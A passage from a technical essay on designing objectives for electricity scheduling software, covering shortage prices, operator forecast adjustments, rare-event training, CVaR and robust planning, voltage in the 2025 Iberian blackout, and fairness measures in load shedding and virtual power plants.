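where $f(\hat z)$ is the cost of the plan made from the forecast and $f(z^{*})$ is the cost of the plan that a perfect forecast would have given. Because of the square, a plan that looks $1,000 too cheap is as bad as one that is $1,000 too dear. Yet a plan may look cheap because it prepares for too little demand, and this loss contains no charge for the shortage that follows. The counterfactual version is quicker to train. In their tests on a standard 118-node network, the fastest set-up took 1.68 minutes for each pass through the data, against 9.88 minutes for the closed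 loop. Those tests measured training speed and did not establish savings over ordinary forecasts. A designer who picks the quicker version to save computing time has also changed the objective.

### When operators adjust the forecast by hand

People sometimes build caution into a forecast by hand, without training a model. Xu and Teng, citing earlier work, report that operators of the Californian grid may deliberately adjust load forecasts to make the resulting schedule easier to run, for instance by having more capacity that can ramp up. Xu and Teng give no figures for how often operators do this or how large the adjustments are, so their report is little more than evidence that the practice exists.

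An adjustment of this kind can override the shortage price written in the objective. Suppose the three-generator scheduler prices unserved energy at $1,000/MWh, too low to justify readying C, and the operator raises the forecast from 150 to 165 MW. The software now calculates that leaving C off would cause a certain 5 MW shortage and $5,000 in penalties. Readying and running C would cost $2,500, so the software schedules it. An operator who raises the forecast because of the 1% risk is acting on a shortage price of at least $6,767/MWh, whatever price the objective contains.

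Not every adjustment points to a missing aim, since the operator may simply know that the forecast is wrong. Records can help to tell these apart. If the adjusted forecasts land closer to actual demand than the raw ones, the operators are correcting errors. If the raw forecasts were already right on average and the operators still raise them before every evening ramp, they are buying something that the objective does not pay for. In the Californian example that would be the ability to increase output quickly, and the designer can ask for it directly:

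$$\sum_i \min\big(R_i^{\mathrm{up}}u_{i,t},\ \overline{P}_i u_{i,t}-p_{i,t}\big)\ \ge\ \rho_t.$$

Each term is the output unit $i$ could add within the next hour, limited by its ramp rate and unused capacity, and $\rho_t$ is the total the operator wants available. Unlike an inflated forecast, this doesn't make the scheduler plan for demand nobody expects.

Before training, the designer has to decide whether the model or the operators will provide the safety margin. A model that copies past schedules will also copy the operators' margin, and if they keep raising the forecast after it enters service, the system will carry the margin twice. The same can happen with a decision-focused forecaster, which already errs on the high side where shortages are expensive. If an agent is trained in a simulator that never runs short of ramping capacity, the operators' extra units only add to its costs, so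 it will learn to switch them off.

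## Making rare events count

A high shortage price affects what a scheduler learns only if shortages occur during training. Rare events may be missing from the training data, or they may be present but carry too little weight in an objective that averages over all hours. The simulator may also be unable to produce them because it omits the physics or the shared causes behind them. Each of these problems needs its own remedy. For example, making the objective more cautious doesn't make up for a lack of storms in the data, and a scheduler can't learn about voltage from more data if its simulator doesn't model it.

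### Rare hours missing from the training data

Suppose the three-generator scheduler learns from 100 hours drawn at random. Each hour has a 99% chance of ordinary demand, so the chance that none of them contains the 190 MW peak is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

In more than a third of such training runs, readying C costs $2,000 every time and never saves anything. In those runs, even a very high shortage price gives the learner no reason to ready C, because the price is multiplied by a shortage of zero.

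With 299 hours of data, the chance of missing the peak drops below 5%. Reaching the same threshold for an event that occurs in one hour in ten years takes about 262,000 hours, or 30 years of records. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats hours as independent. A cold spell or a hurricane lasts for days, so a decade of hourly data may contain one such event or none. Similar arithmetic limits what a short field trial can show.

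Some training methods shorten the record much further. In *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning and Risk-Triggered Re-Optimization*, Cao and Xu (2026) forecast demand for a microgrid, a small local network that can trade with the main grid. They train each day's model on the previous 14 days. If a kind of day occurs once in a hundred days, the chance that a 14-day window contains none is $0.99^{14}$, or about 87%.

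Rare cases can also be lost when designers reduce the number of scenarios to save computing time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generate 1,000 random scenarios of solar output and demand and reduce them to 20 for training. They use k-means clustering, which groups similar scenarios and replaces each group with its average, so a few extreme weeks can end up represented by a milder one.

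*Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (Anam, Vu and Zhang, 2024) builds scenarios from the failure probability of each component and discards those whose probability is below a threshold. Suppose a network has 20 components, each with a 1% chance of failing, and the threshold is 0.1%. The chance that a given pair fails and nothing else does is about 0.008%, so the threshold removes every double failure. But there are 190 pairs, so the chance that exactly two components fail is about 1.6%, higher than the chance of the peak in the three-generator example.

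A designer can draw rare cases more often than they occur and correct for this in the loss. If $\pi_s$ is the real probability of scenario $s$ and $\tilde\pi_s$ its probability in training, then

$$\sum_s \pi_s L_s=\sum_s \tilde\pi_s\,\frac{\pi_s}{\tilde\pi_s}\,L_s,$$

so multiplying each loss $L_s$ by $\pi_s/\tilde\pi_s$ restores the true average. Let peaks make up 20% of the training hours instead of 1%. Each peak gets a weight of 0.05 and each ordinary hour a weight of about 1.24. At a shortage price of $10,000/MWh, leaving C off costs $300,000 in a peak, and $0.2\times0.05\times300{,}000$ gives the correct $3,000. The estimate also becomes steadier: over 100 hours its standard error falls from about $2,985, nearly as large as the quantity itself, to $600.

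Leaving out the weights changes the objective. At $1,000/MWh, leaving C off is cheaper, with a true average cost of $300 compared with $2,030 for readying it. In an unweighted sample with 20% peaks, those averages become $6,000 and $2,600, so the scheduler readies C, and nobody can tell why from the documented price. The weights are accurate only if the estimate of how often the event happens is accurate. If the designer assumes 1% and the real frequency is 0.5%, the objective counts shortages at twice their true cost.

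Oversampling peaks does little for a model trained to imitate a solver that had access to actual demand. Suppose the information available beforehand is the same every day, and the exact solver, using actual demand, readied unit C only on the 1% of days with a peak. A model trained on these plans with cross-entropy learns to give C a probability of 1%, so a rule that switches on units above 50% leaves C off. Oversampling peaks to 20% of the data raises the probability to 20%, and C still stays off. To learn a precaution, the model has to imitate a solver that plans for both possible demand levels without access to the actual one.

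For events with no precedent in the records, designers write stress scenarios, such as a colder spell than any measured or the loss of a gas pipeline. These scenarios have no observed frequency, so whoever sets their weight in training decides how much the scheduler will spend on preparing for them. Training repeatedly on one scenario also teaches the scheduler its accidental details. If the invented peak always comes at six in the evening, the scheduler may learn to have its batteries full at six and empty by eight. Designers can vary the timing and severity, and they need to keep some scenarios out of training to use as independent tests. A systematic search for inputs that make the scheduler fail can find scenarios that nobody thought to write.

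### Averages, bad cases and the worst case

Even with perfect data, an objective built on the average may accept rare large losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst stated share of cases. For a loss $L$ and a level $\alpha$, such as 95%,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min_{v}\Big\{v+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-v,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $v$ is the value at risk, the loss that the plan exceeds in no more than a share $1-\alpha$ of cases. The formula adds the average amount by which losses beyond that point exceed it.

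This example uses a shortage price of $1,000/MWh and leaves out the running costs of A and B, which are the same whether C is off or ready. With C off, the loss is zero in 99% of hours and $30,000 in the other 1%. The best $v$ is zero, and CVaR at 95% is $0.01\times30{,}000/0.05=$ $6,000. With C ready, the loss is $2,000 in ordinary hours and $5,000 in the peak, when C burns $3,000 of fuel. The best $v$ is $2,000, and CVaR is $2{,}000+0.01\times3{,}000/0.05=$ $2,600.

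| What the objective counts | C off | C ready | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all hours | $300 | $2,030 | Off |
| Average of the worst 20% | $1,500 | $2,150 | Off |
| Average of the worst 5% | $6,000 | $2,600 | Ready |
| The worst case | $30,000 | $5,000 | Ready |

The peak makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of hours, so CVaR treats a 1% event as if its probability were 20%. Its figures therefore match those of the unweighted oversample, although here the designer has stated the preference openly. The choice of how large a share of the worst hours to use matters as much as the choice of price. In this example, the scheduler readies C for any share below 13.5%.

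CVaR alone barely registers what happens in ordinary hours. A plan that wastes money on a mild day has the same CVaR as a thrifty one if the waste stays below $v$. Designers often combine the two measures,

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[L]+\beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L),$$

and in the example C becomes worth readying once $\beta$ passes about 0.34. They also have to say what counts as one case. The worst 5% of hours and the worst 5% of weeks give different objectives, because the CVaR of a total generally differs from the sum of the hourly CVaRs.

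The definition of loss also needs checking. Anam and colleagues train a reinforcement-learning agent on CVaR, with larger weights for critical customers. They define the loss in a scenario as the expected load served minus the load actually served. If the expected load served is the plan's own average, a plan that left every customer half supplied in every scenario would have no loss. Measuring the loss from full demand or a fixed target avoids this.

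Robust optimisation drops probabilities and prepares for the worst member of a chosen set $K$:

$$\min_{u}\Big[c(u)+\max_{k\in K}\ \min_{p}\ h(p;u,k)\Big].$$

Here $u$ is the commitment, $c(u)$ is its cost, $k$ is an event, $p$ is the dispatch after the event, and $h$ is the cost of that dispatch. This suits hazards whose probability nobody can estimate, but the schedule then depends on where the boundary of the set is drawn, because an event just outside it has no influence. At $1,000/MWh, a robust scheduler whose set includes the peak would pay up to $27,000 to ready C, even if the peak came once in a million hours and the precaution saved less than three cents an hour on average.

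### What caution costs in recent studies

Zhang and colleagues trained agents to run three microgrids for a week. Each microgrid had a gas turbine, solar panels, a battery and homes to supply, and the three together could draw at most 900 kW from the main grid. Demand beyond that limit went unserved, at a penalty of 10 yuan/kWh. A risk-neutral agent left 470.5 kWh unserved on average in the worst tenth of cases. The risk-sensitive version reduced this to 72.7 kWh but raised total cost by 1.8%, from 173,537 to 176,677 yuan. It charged the batteries at midday and ran the turbines harder in the afternoon, before the evening peak. A version that averaged the worst half of cases turned the turbines down in mid-afternoon, so they could not ramp up in time.

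The extra 3,140 yuan implies a higher shortage price than the documented one. If shortages occur only in the worst tenth of weeks, the reduction averages about 40 kWh a week across all weeks, so each kilowatt-hour of shortage avoided costs about 79 yuan. However, the tail figures are based on only two weeks, the worst tenth of the 20 equally likely test weeks.

The reward in this design is the negative of operating cost. The scheduler's caution comes from the critic, the part of the system that estimates how good a situation is and thereby steers training. The critic predicts 32 points of the distribution of future returns and passes on the CVaR instead of the mean. An auditor who read only the reward code would think the scheduler was risk-neutral. The evidence for its caution comes from the paper's tests, since the mathematical argument concludes only that training reaches a local optimum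 of *expected* return.

Cao and Xu apply CVaR to a forecaster's errors. The forecasting loss gives equal weight to the average error and the average of the worst 5% of errors, and a further term measures the cost of the resulting plans. A robust optimiser then plans for every path of demand inside the forecast's 90% interval. On one extreme day in a 33-node test network, adding CVaR to the method reduced operating cost from $4,297 to $4,175 and the average cost in the worst tenth of cases from $4,609 to $4,449.

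These savings probably have little to do with rare events. The method saved 2.7% over the extreme days and 3.0% over typical days, so most of the gain seems to come from a better forecast in general. The CVaR term gives extra weight to days that are hard to predict, which are not necessarily days when a shortage would be expensive. It gives no extra weight to a predictable evening when the grid connection is nearly full. The method does add caution in another way, because the robust optimiser guards against the worst path inside wide intervals. These nominal 90% intervals contained actual demand 99% to 100% of the time on the two days examined in detail.

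Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Climate Risk-Aware Electricity Dispatch*, plan a day in Puerto Rico 56 hours after Hurricane Fiona blacked out the island in September 2022. About 950,000 customers were still without power in unusual heat. Their scheduler is an exact optimisation and does not learn. It doesn't know when each of 948 feeders, the local lines that serve customers, will come back, or how much air conditioning the reconnected customers will run. It keeps a margin on every equipment limit using entropic value at risk,

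$$\mathrm{EVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\inf_{r>0}\ \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{rL}]}{1-\alpha}.$$

The exponential in EVaR gives large losses extra weight, so EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level. In the three-generator example at 95%, leaving generator C off has an EVaR of about $23,000, nearly four times its CVaR.

The cautious plan raised operating cost by 8.7%, or about $5,600 a day, compared with a plan that ignored the uncertainty. It cut the extra energy needed to keep generators and batteries within their limits from 192.5 to 3.7 MWh on average, and from 574.8 to 69.5 MWh in the worst 5% of cases. Cai and colleagues price that energy at $189/MWh, so the total cost including it fell by 30%. The test favours their method because it draws its 10,000 sample days from the same probability model that the scheduler uses.

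*Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (Dai, Conejo and Qiu, 2026) presents a method for choosing which generators to have running before a hurricane cuts transmission lines along one of several listed paths. The method starts with the best plan for calm weather, finds the storm path that would do the most damage under that plan, adds the path to the problem and solves again. In a 200-node model of central Illinois, it stopped after adding three of 15 paths. In the worst storm, the resulting robust plan served all customers, while the ordinary plan incurred a penalty of 12.7 million for unserved energy. Commitment and generation costs were 40% higher under the robust plan, at about 411,000 compared with 292,000, partly because it used fuel to supply customers who lost power under the ordinary plan.

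The robust plan helped less in a 24-node network, where each storm path split the grid in two. It raised those costs by 31% and cut the penalty by only 19%, to 184 million, because generators on one side could not supply customers on the other. An operator would also want to know what the plan costs on days when the storm misses, which will be most days.

### Links between hours and between failures

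A simulator can reproduce every hour's statistics and still rule out the event that matters. In Puerto Rico, a feeder that is restored stays connected for the rest of the day, so an early repair adds demand in every later hour. Cai and colleagues compared their model with one that had the same spread of demand in each hour but treated the hours as independent. In the independent version, high and low hours cancelled out, so the range of total demand over the day, which is what a battery has to handle, was half as wide.

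They then scheduled the batteries with an hourly model that also merged the weather scenarios. The model was supposed to keep the risk of breaking each limit to 10%, but the battery limit broken most often was broken on 31% of the sample days. That rate stayed between 29% and 34% as the permitted risk was lowered from 20% to 5%, because the model contained no days when demand stayed high for many hours in a row.

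A simulator that treats generator failures as independent can underestimate how often many units fail together from a shared cause. Suppose it has 100 equal generators, each with an independent 10% chance of being out. The number out averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so training will practically never include a day with 40 out. But if deep cold raises every unit's chance of failure to 40%, then 40 out is an ordinary result on a very cold day.

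Texas had such a week in February 2021. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for reliability standards in North America, published their joint investigation that November. They counted 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units across Texas and neighbouring states. Frozen equipment caused 44% of them and fuel problems caused 31%. In ERCOT's area, an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable for more than two days. ERCOT ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW and fell unevenly across communities.

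Given the weather forecast and a realistic estimate of which units would fail, a scheduler that balances only energy could have predicted part of this, because its balance equation would have shown a huge shortage. It could have readied every unit that still worked and saved stored energy for the worst hours. It could not have supplied the missing 20,000 MW, and ordinary planning data would have led it to underestimate the gap. ERCOT's most severe planning case for that winter had a peak of about 67,200 MW, but ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached 76,800 MW without the cuts. Of the outages due to freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the unit's documented limit, so a simulator built on those limits would have counted the units as available.

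An energy balance also omits the gas system's dependence on electricity and the risk of grid collapse. Gas plants needed fuel from wells and processing sites that ran on electricity, and the investigators attributed 21.5% of the fall in gas production to power losses at such sites, from deliberate cuts or storm damage. A scheduler that doesn't model the gas network counts a power cut only as lost demand, although cutting power to these sites can also reduce electricity supply. The grid also came close to collapse. Frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, and after nine minutes about 17,000 MW more generation would have disconnected automatically. An hourly simulation records the unserved energy for that hour but not how close the system came to complete failure.

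### Voltage and the Iberian blackout

Most scheduling models simplify the network as well. The common "DC" approximation leaves out voltage levels, losses and reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that delivers no net energy but raises or lowers voltage. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of this simplification in the Illinois model. When they checked the plans against the full equations, the robust plan made with the DC approximation still had a penalty of 984,000 for unserved energy. A plan made with a closer approximation had no such penalty, but took 7.6 hours to compute instead of 38 minutes. The DC model had predicted almost the same penalty as the full equations gave, so the shortage was visible in advance, but optimizing with that model did not find a commitment that avoided it.

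Dai and colleagues' closer model still leaves out failures caused by a shortage of voltage control. To make sure that a solution exists, they give every node without a generator a device that supplies or absorbs as much reactive power as the node needs, so a scheduler trained on this network would never run short of the means to control voltage.

Voltage was central to the blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a factual account that October and its final report in March 2026. There was no shortage of energy beforehand, and Spain was scheduled to export to France, Portugal and Morocco. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, among other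 steps. These steps also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines push it up.

Shortly before 12:33, generators began to disconnect, many of them because of high voltage. Each loss left fewer machines absorbing reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines, so voltage rose again and more generators tripped. The grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss. Automatic relays cut customers off as frequency fell, but that measure is meant for supply shortages, and removing demand tends to raise voltage. The panel's final report describes many interacting factors, including the oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators.

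A scheduler that balances only energy would have detected almost none of this. Its hourly plan for midday would have met demand with power to spare, so its shortage price would not have applied. Yet one of the causes was a commitment decision. The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, found that a power station scheduled to help control voltage became unavailable the evening before, and that the operator did not schedule a replacement for the middle of the day. Running an extra thermal unit on a sunny spring day adds cost and no benefit under an energy-only objective.

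The designer can give such a unit a value by adding a requirement for each area $a$ of the grid,

$$\sum_{i\in a} Q_i\,u_{i,t}\ \ge\ \underline{Q}_{a,t},$$

where $Q_i$ is the reactive power that unit $i$ can absorb when it is on and $\underline{Q}_{a,t}$ is the amount that engineers judge the area to need. The figures for $Q_i$ should come from measured performance, because the Spanish inquiry also found that several plants with a duty to control voltage absorbed less than the rules required. The constraint covers only the commitment side of the problem. Oscillations and chains of automatic disconnections unfold within seconds, so engineers have to test the finished plan in a separate simulation that includes voltages, machine controls and protection settings.

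## Deciding who bears cuts and inconvenience

A shortage price penalizes total unserved energy, regardless of which customers lose supply. If the objective has no term for how losses are spread among customers, small differences in price or in the network determine who bears them. The same is true of milder burdens, such as curtailed solar output, battery wear and cold rooms.

### Why the cheapest plan concentrates the cut

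Suppose generator C is off and demand reaches 190 MW, so the scheduler has to cut 30 MW. The North needs 110 MW and the South 80 MW. The shortage price is $10,000/MWh in the North and $9,900/MWh in the South, a gap small enough to come from noise in a customer survey. The cheapest plan cuts all 30 MW from the South, or 37.5% of its demand. Cutting both areas by the same percentage, 15.8%, would cost about $1,737 more, or 0.6%.

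If $x_S$ is the South's cut, the total penalty is

$$10{,}000\,(30-x_S)+9{,}900\,x_S = 300{,}000-100\,x_S.$$

Each megawatt-hour of cuts moved from the North to the South saves $100, from the first to the thirtieth, so the scheduler keeps moving cuts until it reaches a limit. This is typical of linear problems, where if a best plan exists, one can be found at a corner of the set of allowed plans. A price gap of one cent would produce the same split. With no gap, every split costs the same and the solver's tie-breaking picks one. If the same shortage happens ten times, the South loses 300 MWh and the North loses nothing.

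A penalty that grows with the depth of the cut removes the jump. Let area $i$ have demand $D_i$ and cut $x_i$, and charge

$$\lambda_i x_i+\frac{b}{2}\,\frac{x_i^2}{D_i}.$$

Cutting one more megawatt-hour in area $i$ then costs $\lambda_i+b\,x_i/D_i$. The best plan makes this cost equal in both areas, so their percentage cuts differ by only $(\lambda_N-\lambda_S)/b$. With $b$ at $10,000/MWh, the South loses 16.4% and the North 15.4%. The added term can also be justified without appealing to fairness. If customers can give up their first few megawatt-hours more easily than their last, a flat price is inaccurate.

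The cut can concentrate even when all areas have the same price. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, put the same penalty, $500,000/MWh, on lost load at every node of a 14-node test network. They doubled its demand to 518 MW and removed the largest generator, which left 440 MW of capacity. The cheapest plan cut load at only three of the 11 nodes with demand, and one of them lost almost all of its load. Losses and network limits concentrated the cut here, as the $100 gap did in the two-area case.

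A learned scheduler can learn the same bias from its reward. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated control tasks, includes one in which agents curtail and shift demand on a local network. The reward is the negative of the network's losses, and a separate cost signal records voltage violations. Neither accounts for how the cuts are shared among customers. More power is lost on the way to the far end of a line, so an agent would usually earn the most reward by curtailing customers there.

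### What to share, between whom and over what period

Before choosing a formula, the designer has to decide what the scheduler should share out. Moring, Farrell and Mathieu (2024) point out in *Fair-Over-Time Distributed Energy Resource Coordination* that controllers of household devices can wear out some batteries sooner than others and let some homes drift further from their set temperature. The designer could also consider bills and curtailed solar output. Equalising one of these can make another less equal. A household with a large battery might deliver more energy than its neighbours, earn more and wear out its equipment faster.

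Whether a plan looks even also depends on which groups the designer compares. These can be households, feeders, districts, or groups defined by income or ethnicity, and a plan that is even at one level may be very uneven at another. For example, the North and South could face equal percentage cuts while some streets within each area lose power far more often than others. An auditor needs to know which groups the designer compared and whether the data exist to repeat the comparison.

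Fairness also depends on the period over which cuts are compared. Splitting each 30 MW cut in proportion to demand costs an extra $1,737. Sending the whole cut to the North in 58% of shortages and to the South in the rest costs the same on average and, over the long run, cuts the same percentage of each area's demand, but one area loses a great deal in each shortage. Rotation may suit short cuts, but it is a poor rule for a four-day freeze that happens once a decade.

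Using a simulated 56-node network in which the scheduler caps how much power each node may export, Moring and colleagues measured the effect of the period over which fairness is applied. With no fairness term, nodes at the ends of the lines received very small caps, and the smallest was zero throughout. A version that was fair in each time step raised the smallest total for any node to 1.44 units and reduced the network's total allowance by 7.9%. A version that was fair over the whole period raised the smallest total much further, to 2.53, and reduced the allowance only slightly more, by 8.2%. A third version, which gave more weight to nodes with heavy past curtailment, spread curtailment most evenly but reduced the allowance by 14.6%. All of them used perfect forecasts.

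A learned scheduler can rotate cuts and inconvenience among customers only if its inputs include what each customer has already borne. If its only input is the current hour's demand, it will handle a tenth shortage as if it were the first.

### Four measures that can disagree

Let $r_i=x_i/D_i$ be the share of its demand that area $i$ loses. Equal shares means $r_1=r_2=\dots=r_n$. A rule that protects the worst-off customer instead minimises the largest share,

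$$\min_x\ \max_i\ r_i.$$

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, compares every pair. Fang and colleagues apply it to shares of demand:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |r_i-r_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average share. It is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when a single area bears everything. In their review of fairness on local networks, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, give a version that divides by $n^2$ instead of $n(n-1)$. With two areas that halves the result, so a limit of 0.3 means little until the formula is known.

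Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, introduced epsilon-fairness. They require

$$\big(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt n\big)\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}\ \le\ \textstyle\sum_i x_i,$$

where $\varepsilon=0$ allows any split and $\varepsilon=1$ allows only equal cuts. A solver can handle this limit efficiently because the constraint is convex. It is also equivalent to a limit on Jain's index, an older measure from telecommunications,

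$$J=\frac{\big(\sum_i x_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2},$$

because the sum of the cuts divided by the square root of the sum of their squares equals $\sqrt{nJ}$.

Sundar and colleagues apply their limit to megawatts, whereas Fang and colleagues measure shares of demand. In the two-area example the two choices rank the plans differently:

| Plan for a 30 MW cut | North loses | South loses | Penalty | Gini of shares | Epsilon of megawatts |
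|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0% | 37.5% | $297,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal percentages | 15.8% | 15.8% | $298,737 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Equal megawatts | 13.6% | 18.8% | $298,500 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

A Gini limit of 0.1 rejects equal megawatts, and an epsilon requirement of 0.98 rejects equal percentages. Both schedulers could carry the label "fair".

Measures can also rank plans differently when they use the same quantity. Suppose C is ready, so there is enough power for everyone, but a damaged line can carry only 60 MW into the South. The South loses 25% of its demand whatever the scheduler does. Serving the North in full gives a Gini coefficient of 1. Cutting the North by 25% as well lowers it to 0, although the extra 27.5 MW cut helps nobody. The worst-off rule gives both plans the same score. A leximin rule breaks the tie in favour of serving the North in full, because it minimises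 the largest loss, then the next largest, and so on. *Fairly Wired* (2025) works towards such a rule for places where supply regularly falls short of demand, with the added condition that the households connected at any moment must form an unbroken network with the power station.

### What fair load shedding cost in simulations

When Fang and colleagues tightened their Gini limit from 1 to 0.05 on the overloaded 14-node network, the cuts spread over more nodes, the amount of load cut rose by 1.03 MW, and total cost rose by 1.27%. The $500,000/MWh penalty for cutting load makes up nearly the whole cost, so the extra cuts account for almost all of the increase. Limits above about 0.8 had no effect because the cheapest plan already met them. An auditor who finds a fairness limit in the code should therefore check whether it ever changes a plan.

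Sundar and colleagues found that fairness added much more to the total load cut in bad cases. They ran 9,765 scenarios on a 14-node network, each with five damaged lines, and measured the "price of fairness", the relative increase in total load cut. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the worst scenario required cutting 24% more load than the plan with the smallest total cut. At 0.5 it required 142% more, and at 0.9 about 400% more. Every scenario had a plan that met the fairness limit up to 0.5, but 813 had none at 0.6. At 0.9, the paper's table lists 1,715 scenarios without such a plan, but its text implies 3,155. Only 634 scenarios allowed perfectly equal cuts.

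The results differ partly because one study reports a single case and the other a worst case, but the type of failure matters too. When a generator fails, the shortage is system-wide, and the operator can choose where to make the cuts. When lines fail, the shortage may be confined to the area they supply, as with the damaged line in the South, and the operator can equalise cuts only by cutting off people who could have been served. A designer should expect fairness to require few extra cuts in the first situation and should relax the limit in the second.

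Sundar and colleagues also tried to make plans fairer by changing the objective to minimise the sum of the cuts, each raised to a power $p$. With $p=10$, they report a maximum price of fairness of 7,280. The method itself can't produce a value that high, because minimising this sum can multiply the total cut by at most $n^{1-1/p}$, which is less than 9 on this network. The likely cause is numerical error in scenarios where almost nothing had to be cut.

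Their test of weights is more useful. Designers sometimes give important or disadvantaged customers a higher shortage price and call the result equitable. Doubling the weight on two loads shifted cuts to other loads but left the cuts about as unevenly shared, with the average Gini coefficient falling only from 0.86 to 0.85. Combined with an epsilon limit of 0.6, the same weights reduced the two loads' share of the total cut from 17.9% to 2.5%, while the limit kept the overall split from becoming too uneven. Such a design can give a hospital priority without making one district absorb all the remaining cuts.

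### Fairness in virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a large number of home batteries, electric cars and appliances that a company, called an aggregator, operates as if they were one power station. The aggregator pays households for the energy they supply or refrain from using. If it simply maximises profit, it calls on the cheapest and most flexible households again and again. Using data from a Norwegian field experiment, *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that these households tended to have higher incomes.

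They compared three aims: equal energy supplied, equal prices paid, and equal net benefit to each household. In their model the aggregator can't fully achieve all three without losing its entire profit. Applied separately and in full to the Norwegian data, in a case where the aggregator collects 80% of the households' usual demand, they had these effects:

| What the aggregator equalises | Its profit | Households' total net benefit |
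|---|---|---|
| Energy supplied | −0.69% | +11.91% |
| Price paid | −2.32% | +29.42% |
| Net benefit | −6.45% | +50.47% |

The totals don't show which households gain. In Chen and colleagues' simplified model with two types of household, equal prices never help the less flexible type and can push it out of the scheme. Equalising net benefit protects the less flexible type but brings no gain to the more flexible one. Chen and colleagues assume that the aggregator knows exactly how every household will respond to a price, which no real aggregator does.

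Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *Fairness as an Investment* that fairness need not reduce profit, because households called on more often stay engaged and offer more later. They argue that this effect is strongest for households that have taken part least, so spreading calls more evenly would increase the total available for an expensive evening. They simulated 257 Norwegian households over 225 events and limited the gap between the most-used and least-used household. Moderate limits raised long-run profit. Near-equal use reduced the Gini coefficient from between 0.36 and 0.38 to about 0.25, but strict limits could lose money because the aggregator had to turn down energy it could have sold. Relaxing the limit in those cases recovered much of the profit and left the Gini coefficient almost unchanged.

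The gain depends on how strongly past participation affects later participation. When Chen and Xu weakened that link, the gain shrank, and at high fairness levels it disappeared. Their evidence for the link is that households with a stronger recent response also respond more strongly to the next event, but this could partly reflect lasting differences in how willing households are to take part. They also multiplied wholesale prices by about 40 to reach a level households would accept. The study shows that fairness can produce a gain under plausible assumptions. To find out whether it does in practice, an operator would need a trial that varies how often it calls on similar households.

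### Fairness in a learned scheduler's reward

Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put fairness directly into a training reward. Their agents trade solar power between neighbours in hourly auctions. After each auction a large language model reads the record of trades and returns three scores between 0 and 1. Once the bonuses reach full strength, seller $i$ receives

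$$R_i=\pi_i+\beta_1F^{\mathrm{grid}}+\beta_2F^{\mathrm{price}}+\beta_3F^{\mathrm{sellers}}\frac{q_i}{\sum_k q_k},$$

where $\pi_i$ is profit and $q_i$ is the energy that the seller sold. $F^{\mathrm{grid}}$ is high when neighbours supply each other instead of buying from the grid, $F^{\mathrm{price}}$ when prices are close together, and $F^{\mathrm{sellers}}$ when sellers have similar sales. The bonuses start at zero and grow during the 10,000 training episodes, so the agents learn to trade first.

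In a simulated community of ten sellers and three consumers over 90 days, Jain's index stayed above 0.90 in about two-thirds of hours and never fell below 0.70. Jadhav and colleagues report bills 27% to 28% lower than if consumers had bought only from the grid. With household data from Europe, the saving was about 30%. But they report no run without the fairness bonuses, so the effect of fairness can't be separated from the effect of letting neighbours trade, and they don't report what fairness costs. The bills are also hard to reconcile with the trades. At around $310 a month each, the three consumers would have paid about $2,790 over the 90 days, but all the energy bought in the simulation would have cost at most about $1,400.

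The seller bonus can encourage the domination it is meant to prevent, because it is multiplied by the seller's portion of total sales. Suppose $F^{\mathrm{sellers}}$ behaves like Jain's index and ten sellers start with 10% each. If one seller doubles its portion to 20% and the others' portions shrink equally, the index falls from 1 to 0.90, but that seller's bonus rises from $0.10\beta_3$ to $0.18\beta_3$. $F^{\mathrm{grid}}$ measures local trading, which a community could achieve even with one seller supplying everyone.

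A designer can avoid most of these problems by calculating the scores with a published formula, giving every agent the same bonus for an even outcome, and training one version with the fairness weights set to zero for comparison.

### Who lost power in real outages

Evidence from Texas in February 2021 shows how unevenly cuts can fall. The Rockefeller Foundation noted that no public data on blackouts existed below county level, so researchers used satellite images of night-time lights. Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Frozen Out in Texas*, matched these images to census data for small areas. From analysis of this kind, UMass Amherst reported a 47% chance of an outage in areas with a high share of minority residents, against 11% in predominantly white areas. Later satellite-based estimates put the gap lower, at 1.5 to 3 times the risk.

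The evidence on income is less clear. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* reports that neither income nor closeness to critical infrastructure could explain the difference between neighbourhoods. In Harris County, which includes Houston, *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* identified 106 of 786 census tracts as badly affected because people's activity there dropped sharply. Those tracts had a median household income of $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county, and a median share of Black residents of 20.4%, compared with 12.0%. The county and statewide results can both be right, since they cover different places and measure different things.

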